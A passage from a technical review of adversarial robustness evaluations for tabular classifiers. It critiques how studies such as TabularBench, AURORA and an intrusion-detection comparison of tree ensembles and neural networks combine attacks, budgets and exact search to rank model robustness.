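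CAA counts an invalid record as a failed attack. This prevents impossible records from making a model look fragile, but it can also make a model look robust, even a differentiable model under a gradient attack, when the attack merely fails to find valid records. On phishing addresses, an older constrained gradient attack lowered the accuracy of a network called TabTransformer only from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%. On botnet traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD caused no errors on any of five networks, while MOEVA lowered the accuracy of one of them, TabNet, from 96.1% to zero.

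*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public benchmark that uses CAA to attack more than 200 models, drawn from five kinds of deep network trained with and without adversarial examples and synthetic data. The tasks are botnet detection, credit scoring, malware detection, phishing detection and predicting survival in intensive care. The benchmark attacks no tree ensembles, even though MOEVA could have run on them and the researchers describe XGBoost as the best non-deep model for these tasks. Clean accuracy was a poor guide to the networks' robustness. On phishing data, the five ordinarily trained networks had accuracies of 92.5% to 94.4% on unaltered addresses, but 8.9% to 58.0% under CAA.

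Simonetto and colleagues also found no relation, for ordinarily trained networks, between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. A ranking of models under ordinary PGD would therefore poorly predict their ranking under valid attacks.

### Results for XGBoost and the foundation models

Djilani and colleagues also tested the tree ensembles and foundation models on three of the benchmark's datasets. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

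| Model | Attack | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| STG | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| TabTransformer | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| VIME | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 67.1% → 2.8% | 92.5% → 47.1% | 72.3% → 50.3% |
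| TabPFNv2 | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | CAPGD, then MOEVA | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| Random forest | MOEVA only | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | MOEVA only | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |

All the attacked records belong to one class, such as phishing addresses or patients who did not survive, so these accuracies are recall on that class. Recall favours models that assign the class label often. In an additional test on home-loan data, an adversarially trained TabNet kept 100% under CAA because it gave every record the same label. The random forest scored low on the intensive-care data partly because it identified only 49.3% of the patients who did not survive even before the attack.

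The models also learned from different amounts of data. The foundation models accept at most 10,000 examples as context, whereas the credit dataset has 915,000 training records. On the credit data, XGBoost therefore used the full training set, while the foundation models used about 1% of it.

### How much the missing gradient attack matters

Simonetto and colleagues had already run CAPGD and MOEVA separately on the five networks, and their results give an idea of how much MOEVA misses when it runs alone. On the credit data, VIME kept 24.1% accuracy under MOEVA but only 2.4% under the two attacks together. XGBoost, which faced only MOEVA, kept 10.3%, so VIME ranks below it when tested with both attacks but would have ranked well above it with MOEVA alone.

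CAPGD does not work on XGBoost, but other attacks could find errors that MOEVA missed. Those errors could change the ranking only where XGBoost is ahead. On the intensive-care data, four networks kept between 46.0% and 63.6% accuracy after both attacks, while XGBoost kept 35.7% after MOEVA alone, so further attacks on XGBoost could only widen the gap. But XGBoost leads TabPFNv2 by 1.3 points on the credit data and 4.9 on the intensive-care data, and it leads TabICL by 0.1 and 5.2. A slightly better attack on XGBoost could reverse all four of these results.

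The study's transfer attacks show that MOEVA missed many errors on one tree ensemble, the random forest. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on credit records that CAA had created to fool VIME, its accuracy fell to 6.5%. MOEVA had left it with 27.5%, so the attack gap was at least 21 points. In the main results, the forest is the second most robust of the nine models on credit data. With the transfer attack included, the upper bound on its robust accuracy is lower than those of XGBoost and both foundation models.

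XGBoost kept 10.2% under the same transfer attack, almost the same as under MOEVA. The two attacks may have succeeded on different loans. If so, counting a loan as robust only if it withstood both would have given a lower figure. Djilani and colleagues already had the records needed to calculate this.

MOEVA also needed more generations. On phishing data, raising the number from 50 to 200 more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models. The researchers report that the number of generations also affected XGBoost and the random forest. TabPFNv2's 8.9-point lead over XGBoost on phishing data, measured at 100 generations, is therefore also uncertain. In the earlier tests on botnet traffic, VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% after 100 generations to zero after 1,000.

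Although the foundation models have gradients, testing their robustness still required the MOEVA search. On phishing data, CAPGD alone left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy, which would have made it the most robust of the differentiable models. MOEVA lowered its accuracy to 20.2%.

STG's lead on credit data has better support. In the earlier study, CAPGD left it with 55.5%, MOEVA with 55.4%, and a different search method, BF*, with 53.0%. Three attacks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. STG learns to use only some of the features, so it may rely mostly on the 19 that the lender controls and the attacker cannot change. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is correct, a tree ensemble restricted to the same features might be just as robust.

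Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. Their results support this on all three datasets, mainly because of STG, but do not establish whether the foundation models are more or less robust than XGBoost. Exact search could have helped on the phishing data, where the 14 rules are linear or of the form "if this count is above zero, so is that one". A mixed-integer program like that of Kantchelian and colleagues can express such rules, although the solver might have been slow.

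How well a defence appeared to work also depended on the attack. Djilani and colleagues replaced examples in the foundation models' context with adversarial ones that kept their correct labels. When they created these examples with CAPGD, TabPFNv2's accuracy on phishing data rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. When they created the examples with CAA instead, accuracy under CAA rose to 69.4%. They did not harden XGBoost or the random forest, so their results do not show whether the defence puts foundation models ahead of hardened trees.

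### One attack on every model

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) used the same attack on trees, linear models and transformers, which avoided comparing them under different attacks. The attack ranks features by importance, changes them until the predicted class changes, and then uses binary search to move the altered record closer to the original.

The researchers describe the attack as label-only, but it ranks features using SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its features. Calculating these values normally requires output scores, and the fast method for trees also uses the trees' structure. The attack may therefore use more than labels, and the information it uses may differ between models.

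The paper tests eight models on five datasets, using an attack with a step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations. On three of the datasets, the attack succeeded every time on every model. On the other two, its success rates were as follows.

| Model | Forest cover | Credit card approval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.68% | 97.43% |
| Decision tree | 97.61% | 95.73% |
| Random forest | 96.89% | 95.92% |
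| XGBoost | 96.42% | 95.84% |
| CatBoost | 97.12% | 96.05% |
| TabPFN | 95.37% | 96.84% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.49% | 97.58% |
| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |

These rates are too similar to rank the trained models. The decision tree was the easiest of them to fool on the forest data and the hardest on the credit data. RoBERTa without fine-tuning had a clean accuracy of only 47.82% on one dataset and 53.27% on the other, so the attack had fewer correct predictions to overturn.

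The results tables also give no perturbation sizes. Like HopSkipJump, this attack can fool almost any model if its changes are unlimited, so the success rates mean little on their own. Ten steps of 0.1 add up to 1.0, a feature's entire range on a 0–1 scale. If fooling XGBoost took changes of 0.02 and fooling TabPFN took changes of 0.5, the success rates would still be much the same.

Some of the successful attacks may not have caused the model to make a mistake. In the Balance-Scale dataset, the model has to predict which way a scale tips from two weights and their distances from the centre. A weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left (2 × 3 = 6) outweighs a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right (5 × 1 = 5). Moving the left weight to distance 2 reduces its side to 4, so the scale tips right. A model that changes its prediction to right is correct, but the change would still count as a successful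 attack.

Kazoom and colleagues also list their 95.84% success rate against XGBoost on credit data beside the rates of 96.8% and 79.8% that earlier researchers obtained against a neural network with two gradient attacks, LowProFool and DeepFool. The models, attacks and limits on the changes all differ, so these rates can't be used to rank the attacks or the models. The way a study treats invalid records can alone change the success rate greatly. When Simonetto and colleagues required valid records, LowProFool succeeded on only three records across four datasets and five networks.

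Even the comparison with other black-box attacks, which do not use gradients, involves different models. In an earlier paper, the attack succeeded 59.54% of the time on a logistic regression with 84.39% clean accuracy. Kazoom and colleagues' attack succeeded 97.43% of the time, but on their own logistic regression, which had 74.81% clean accuracy. Running both attacks on one model, with the same limit, would have shown which was stronger.

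### Why averaging over attacks misleads

Running several attacks is safer than relying on one, but only if the results are combined properly. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a tool that summarises several attacks in a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{T + C + D}{3}.$$

$T$ is the percentage of records that an attack moves into a chosen class, $C$ is the percentage whose predicted class changes, and $D$ is the percentage of clean accuracy lost. AURORA reduces $T$ and $C$ when the altered records are invalid or implausibly far from the originals. It then reports one score based on the average over all attacks and another based on the most effective attack for each goal.

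Silva and colleagues tested CatBoost, a gradient-boosting model, on network traffic with two numerical and two categorical features. They left out the Carlini & Wagner attack because it needs gradients, and used ZOO, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and A2PM, a method suited to tabular data. ZOO changed no predictions, as often happens with trees. A2PM lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%. AURORA labels the average score of 65 "robust" and the worst-case score of 13 "not robust".

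Including an attack that cannot work raises a model's average score, as ZOO's failure did here. Recalculating the score from the published results without ZOO gives about 54, which is "moderately robust" on AURORA's scale. Keeping the Carlini & Wagner attack and counting it as changing nothing would have given a score of about 73.

Averaging success rates across attacks is even more misleading when comparing models. Suppose two gradient attacks, ZOO and a label-only attack fool a neural network on 80%, 80%, 60% and 60% of inputs, an average of 70%. On a tree ensemble, the first three attacks never succeed and the label-only attack succeeds on 80% of inputs, an average of 20%. The ensemble looks more robust, although the strongest attack on each model succeeds on 80% of inputs. Leaving out the two gradient attacks raises the ensemble's average only to 40%, because ZOO can run on it but finds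 no adversarial examples.

A worst-case score still depends on which attacks are available. Without A2PM, and with the other attacks not bound by the rules, the same CatBoost model had a worst-case score of 73 instead of 13. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but the altered records were so implausible that AURORA reduced this figure to 0.12%. Silva and colleagues warn that the resulting score reflects unsuitable attacks and could mislead a user into thinking the model is robust.

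AURORA also uses the single attack that is most effective across the whole test set, so even its worst-case score can be too high when different attacks succeed on different records.

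## Trees and networks tested with several attacks and an exact search

Searching for the worst case works best when every model faces attacks that suit it and an exact search then checks the models that seem most robust. Zaro did both on network traffic, testing a random forest, XGBoost, a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer for tabular data (FT-Transformer). Under the strongest attack on each model at ε = 0.2, both tree ensembles still detected 99.7% of malicious flows, the FT-Transformer 94.6% and the 1D-CNN 90.9%. The exact search then proved that almost none of the flows it covered could evade the trees at the same ε.

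Zaro produced the ranking as a by-product of testing whether a detector that withstands altered versions of known attacks also recognises new kinds of attack, and found that it often does not. When Zaro left each family of attacks out of the training data in turn, the forest detected 76.2% of the missing family's flows on average, XGBoost 40.2%, the 1D-CNN 25.8% and the FT-Transformer 22.8%. The forest and XGBoost are equally robust to small changes, so one could not predict this difference from their robustness.

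### The data and the detectors

CIC-IDS2017 contains simulated attacks and ordinary traffic from five days. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found serious errors in it. The program that groups packets into flows ended a connection as soon as one side had finished sending, when it should have waited for both. The leftover packets became separate flows, which had the same label as the original and made up 25.9% of the dataset. Many flows labelled as attacks contained no data from the attacker. Zaro used a later release that builds on their corrections, labelled these attempted attacks as benign and removed duplicates, which left 1,715,197 flows with 82 features each.

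The network attacks belong to six families: denial of service from one machine, denial of service from many, port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on websites. The forest has 100 trees, and XGBoost has 300 trees of depth 8. The 1D-CNN applies small filters along the list of features. The FT-Transformer turns each feature into a list of 32 numbers and combines these lists using attention, a way of weighting the other features. Zaro trained each model with five random seeds, which changed both the sample of flows and the models' starting conditions.

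All four models give each flow a score and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Zaro set each threshold so that about 1% of benign validation flows would trigger an alarm. The detection rate is the share of malicious flows that trigger an alarm. Without an attack, it was at least 99.9% for every model, so differences in clean accuracy hardly affect the comparison.

### What the attacker may change

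The attacker can change 42 of the 82 features. Those 42 describe the packets that the attacker sends (their number, size and timing) and the flow as a whole, such as its duration. The attacker cannot change the server's responses, the protocol or the TCP flags, which mark events such as the end of a connection.

Zaro measured ε on a logarithmic scale, replacing each value $x$ with $\mathrm{sgn}(x)\log(1+|x|)$ and then rescaling the result to a standard deviation of one. A change of ε multiplies or divides $1+|x|$ by $e^{\varepsilon\sigma}$, where σ is the feature's standard deviation before rescaling. For the median feature, this factor is 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. An attacker could change a typical feature with a value of 999 to anything between about 525 and 1,900 at ε = 0.2, and between about 200 and 5,000 at ε = 0.5. Zaro considers changes up to 0.2 plausible for a real attacker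 and treats 0.5 as a stress test.

After each perturbation, Zaro clipped the values to the range in the training data, rounded features that must be whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order.

### SimBA and the thresholds it can step over

SimBA is the only attack in the study that queries all four models directly. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced this score-based attack for images in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. It picks a direction at random, such as the brightness of one colour in one pixel, and adds a fixed step. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it subtracts the step instead, and if that does not lower the probability either, it leaves the image unchanged and picks another direction.

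This crude method works on neural networks partly because step size matters little. Guo and colleagues found that if a step in some direction lowered an image network's probability for the correct class, a larger step usually lowered it further. Zaro's version goes through the 42 changeable features twice in random order and tries moving each one up or down by the full ε, which takes at most 168 trial queries per flow.

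Like Square Attack, SimBA can step over an interval between thresholds in a tree ensemble. Suppose a detector raises no alarm when a flow's duration increases by 0.05 to 0.12 on the rescaled axis, but does for every other duration within reach. With ε = 0.2, SimBA tries only −0.2 and +0.2, so it misses the evasion.

Zaro therefore added a tree-aware search for the forest and XGBoost. For each changeable feature, the search finds the model's thresholds within the budget, tries values just below and just above each one, plus both ends of the range, and keeps the value with the lowest score. In the example, it tries a value just above 0.05 and succeeds. It goes through the features three times and considers up to 24 thresholds per feature, chosen at random if there are more.

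This search still changes only one feature at a time. If the score falls only when duration and packet size both rise, neither change helps on its own, so SimBA and the tree-aware search reject each one. To cover such combinations, Zaro used the mixed-integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues had introduced for tree ensembles. Here the program looks for any permitted combination of changes that brings the score below the alarm threshold, rather than for the nearest adversarial example. If the solver proves that no such combination exists, the flow is certified.

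### The results

Zaro also ran two transfer attacks, using FGSM and PGD to alter flows against a separately trained neural network and then giving those flows to all four detectors. PGD also ran directly on the 1D-CNN and the FT-Transformer, using their own gradients. A control moved each changeable feature up or down by ε at random. The table gives detection rates averaged over the five seeds. For the exact search, it gives the certified share of flows and the highest possible share, which counts every undecided flow as certified.

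| Procedure | ε | Flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.2 | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| FGSM, transferred | 0.2 | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.2 | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| PGD, own gradients | 0.2 | 14,642 | – | – | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| SimBA | 0.2 | 2,253 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
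| Tree-aware search | 0.2 | 1,032 | 99.7% | 99.7% | – | – |
| Exact search | 0.2 | up to 1,032 | 99.8–99.9% | 100.0% | – | – |
| Random signs | 0.5 | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| FGSM, transferred | 0.5 | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% | 97.3% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.5 | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| PGD, own gradients | 0.5 | 14,642 | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| SimBA | 0.5 | 2,253 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
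| Tree-aware search | 0.5 | 1,032 | 99.3% | 99.2% | – | – |
| Exact search | 0.5 | up to 1,032 | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% | – | – |

At the smaller budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, no procedure lowered any model's detection rate below 99.3%, so those budgets hardly separate the models.

In a further test without a budget, Zaro mixed pairs of flows from different attack families, in proportions between 30:70 and 70:30. The forest detected 94.8% of these hybrids, XGBoost 93.4%, the 1D-CNN 90.8% and the FT-Transformer 70.6%.

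### What each procedure adds to the ranking

The transfer attacks are weak evidence that the trees are robust. Under these attacks, the trees' detection rate stayed at 99.9% or more, but the 1D-CNN's was also 75.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 22.0% under PGD with the network's own gradients on the same number of flows per seed. Transfer attacks alone would have overestimated the 1D-CNN's detection rate by about 54 points. The surrogate was a neural network, so it may have been an even poorer match for the trees.

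Random signs separate the effect of the attack's direction from that of its size. At ε = 0.5, random changes left the 1D-CNN at 96.7%, so nearly all the damage from PGD came from its choice of direction. Transferred changes did no more damage to the trees than random changes did. This random control is much too weak to show that the trees are robust. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 random perturbations per input when random search is used as an attack.

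SimBA gives the first direct test of the trees and the strongest result against the networks. More queries did not make it noticeably stronger on the trees. With five passes instead of two at ε = 0.5, detection was 99.7% for the forest and 99.2% for XGBoost. SimBA tries only the ends of each range, but this cannot explain the trees' high scores, because the tree-aware search found only slightly more evasions than SimBA.

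At ε = 0.2, the exact search proved that 99.8% of flows could not evade detection by the forest. For XGBoost, the figure was 100.0% after rounding. In up to 20,640 searches across both models, both budgets and all seeds, the solver found 55 flows that could evade detection. It left 49 undecided, either because it ran out of time or because its solution did not fool the real model.

Zaro ran no exact search on the networks, but the ranking does not require one because both networks already scored below the forest's certified 99.8% under SimBA.

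The two networks are harder to rank against each other. The FT-Transformer appears ahead by 3.7 points at ε = 0.2, but both figures are upper bounds, and the order reversed in a later test with more realistic flows. At ε = 0.5 its lead is 48 points, so the order would be wrong only if SimBA had missed far more adversarial examples on the FT-Transformer than on the 1D-CNN.

### Different samples for different attacks

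The gradient attacks were run on 14,642 flows per seed, SimBA on 2,253 and the tree-aware search on 1,032. The smaller samples also contain a different mix of attacks. SimBA's sample size is consistent with taking up to 500 flows from each attack family, which would include all 221 botnet flows and all 32 web attacks. These two families would then make up 11% of SimBA's sample, compared with under 2% of the full test set. Zaro reports that the networks are least robust on these two families.

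The mix of families alone can make an attack look stronger. Suppose an attack fools a network on 1% of flows in the four large families and on half the flows in the two small ones. The network would detect 98.2% of flows in the full test set but 93.5% in SimBA's sample.

SimBA's advantage over PGD could be a sign of gradient masking. PGD may well have been too weak, since it took only ten steps and Zaro does not report the step size. But part of SimBA's advantage may come from testing the two attacks on different samples, and running PGD on SimBA's 2,253 flows would show how much.

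The trees' lead does not depend on the mix of families. Zaro also took each family's lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 and averaged the six rates with equal weight. The forest averages 99.5%, XGBoost 99.4%, the FT-Transformer 88.4% and the 1D-CNN 84.7%.

Variation between seeds matters more for the FT-Transformer. Its 94.6% detection rate at ε = 0.2 has a 95% margin of error of 5.4 points, so five trained models are too few to say with confidence how far other FT-Transformers would fall short of the trees. At ε = 0.5, the margin is 15.7 points, but the detection rate is 32 points below the forest's certified share.

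### How Zaro defined the worst case

Zaro's worst-case figure for each model is the lowest average detection rate that any single attack produced at budgets up to 0.2. As in the study of kernel machines, this can be higher than the share of inputs that survive every attack. If the 1D-CNN's detection rates of 97.0% under PGD and 90.9% under SimBA were measured on the same flows, between 87.9% and 90.9% of those flows would survive both attacks, depending on how many flows both attacks succeeded on. Zaro's measure therefore slightly favours the networks. For the trees, detection cannot fall below the certified share under any combination of attacks.

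Two results for XGBoost at ε = 0.2 are inconsistent. The tree-aware search left detection at 99.7%, while the exact search certified 100.0%, and no attack can push detection below the certified share on the same flows with the same permitted changes. The two searches may have used different flows, or the correction after each attack may be the cause, since rounding a feature or reordering a minimum and a mean can move a value slightly outside its permitted range. Zaro does not explain the difference, but at 0.3 percentage points it is too small to affect the trees' lead over the networks.

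### Why the trees may have held up

Zaro did not expect the trees to be so robust and suggests, but has not tested, that many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change. The low alarm threshold could make this protection very strong. Suppose each of the forest's 100 trees votes 0 or 1, the score is their average, and the threshold is 0.05. If five trees vote 1 based only on the server's responses, which the attacker cannot change, the score cannot fall below 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the same guarantee would require 50 such trees.

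Zaro does not report the thresholds, but notes that in a version of the detectors that also identifies the type of attack, the threshold was low enough to flag every flow for which an attack class had the highest score. The certificates apply to detectors set to allow 1% false alarms. A company that wanted fewer false alarms would raise the threshold, which would make evasion easier, and the trees might lose more robustness than the networks.

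The hybrid flows are consistent with Zaro's explanation. Mixing two flows changes all 82 features, including those an attacker cannot reach, and the trees missed 5% to 7% of the hybrids. But hybrids can also lie much further from the original flows than ε = 0.5 allows, so the distance may explain the misses. Repeating the exact search with all 82 features allowed to change would be a better test. If the certified share fell sharply, the trees' robustness would come mainly from the rule about which features are fixed.

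### Flows that no packets could produce

Zaro checked eight relationships between features, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, and found that attacks and mixing broke them in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the procedure and budget. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step in a second run, the lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 was 99.8% for both tree ensembles, 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and 93.2% for the FT-Transformer.

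The trees still lead in this run, but their lead is not proven. Zaro did not repeat the exact search, and the certificates from the earlier search may not cover the recalculated flows. For example, if an attacker increases the bytes by a factor of 1.9 and shortens the duration by the same factor, the rate rises by a factor of 3.6, which may exceed the budget for the rate. The evidence for these flows therefore comes from SimBA and the transfer attacks. Even a flow that satisfies all eight relationships may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

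The ranking also held in two further tests without an exact search. In the first, Zaro trained the models on the earliest 70% of flows and tested them on the rest. The forest scored 98.5%, XGBoost 98.2% and the 1D-CNN 80.3%. The second used three seeds on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, where the forest scored 99.8%, XGBoost 99.1% and the 1D-CNN 96.3%. XGBoost's lead over the 1D-CNN on that dataset is only 2.8 points, and its 99.1% is an upper bound, so SimBA could have missed enough evasions to reverse their order.

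### Why another forest collapsed

Raj and colleagues reported that adversarial examples transferred from a neural network reduced a random forest's accuracy to 26.8% at ε = 0.01. A forest attacked with Zaro's transferred examples kept 100.0% accuracy even at ε = 0.5. The studies differ in several ways, each of which could have contributed to this gap.

| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
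| Dataset | ACI-IoT-2023 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 |
| Flow identifier, ports and timestamp | Kept as features | Removed |
| Features the attack may change | All 30 | 42 of 82 |
| Scale on which ε applies | Raw values with a standard deviation of one | Logarithms with a standard deviation of one |
| Surrogate | The CNN in the comparison | A separately trained network |
| What counts as an error | Any wrong label among 12 | A malicious flow that raises no alarm |

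Identifiers and timestamps may have made the forest in Raj and colleagues' study fragile, and Engelen and colleagues advise leaving them out of training.

The scale could matter as much. Suppose the number of bytes per second has a standard deviation of 1,000,000. On the raw scale, ε = 0.01 then lets an attack add 10,000 bytes per second, which raises a slow flow from 500 to 10,500, a factor of 21. On Zaro's scale, ε = 0.2 lets an attack only about double a typical feature. The budget of 0.01 may therefore have allowed larger changes than 0.2.

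Zaro's test is also easier to pass because it counts fewer outcomes as errors. Raj and colleagues count a mistake if an altered port scan is classified as a ping sweep, but Zaro's detectors only have to raise an alarm. The threshold for an alarm was also low, while Raj and colleagues' forest had to give the correct label the most votes.

The traffic itself is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang, Liu and Dong also used CICIDS2017 for their CARE platform, and score-based attacks fooled their forest and XGBoost far more often than in Zaro's tests. They permitted different changes and probably used different scaling.

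Neither study varied these choices one at a time. Zaro's code is public, so a researcher could restore the raw scale, then the identifiers and timestamps, and then let the attack change every feature. Running the exact search after each step could show which change makes the forest collapse.
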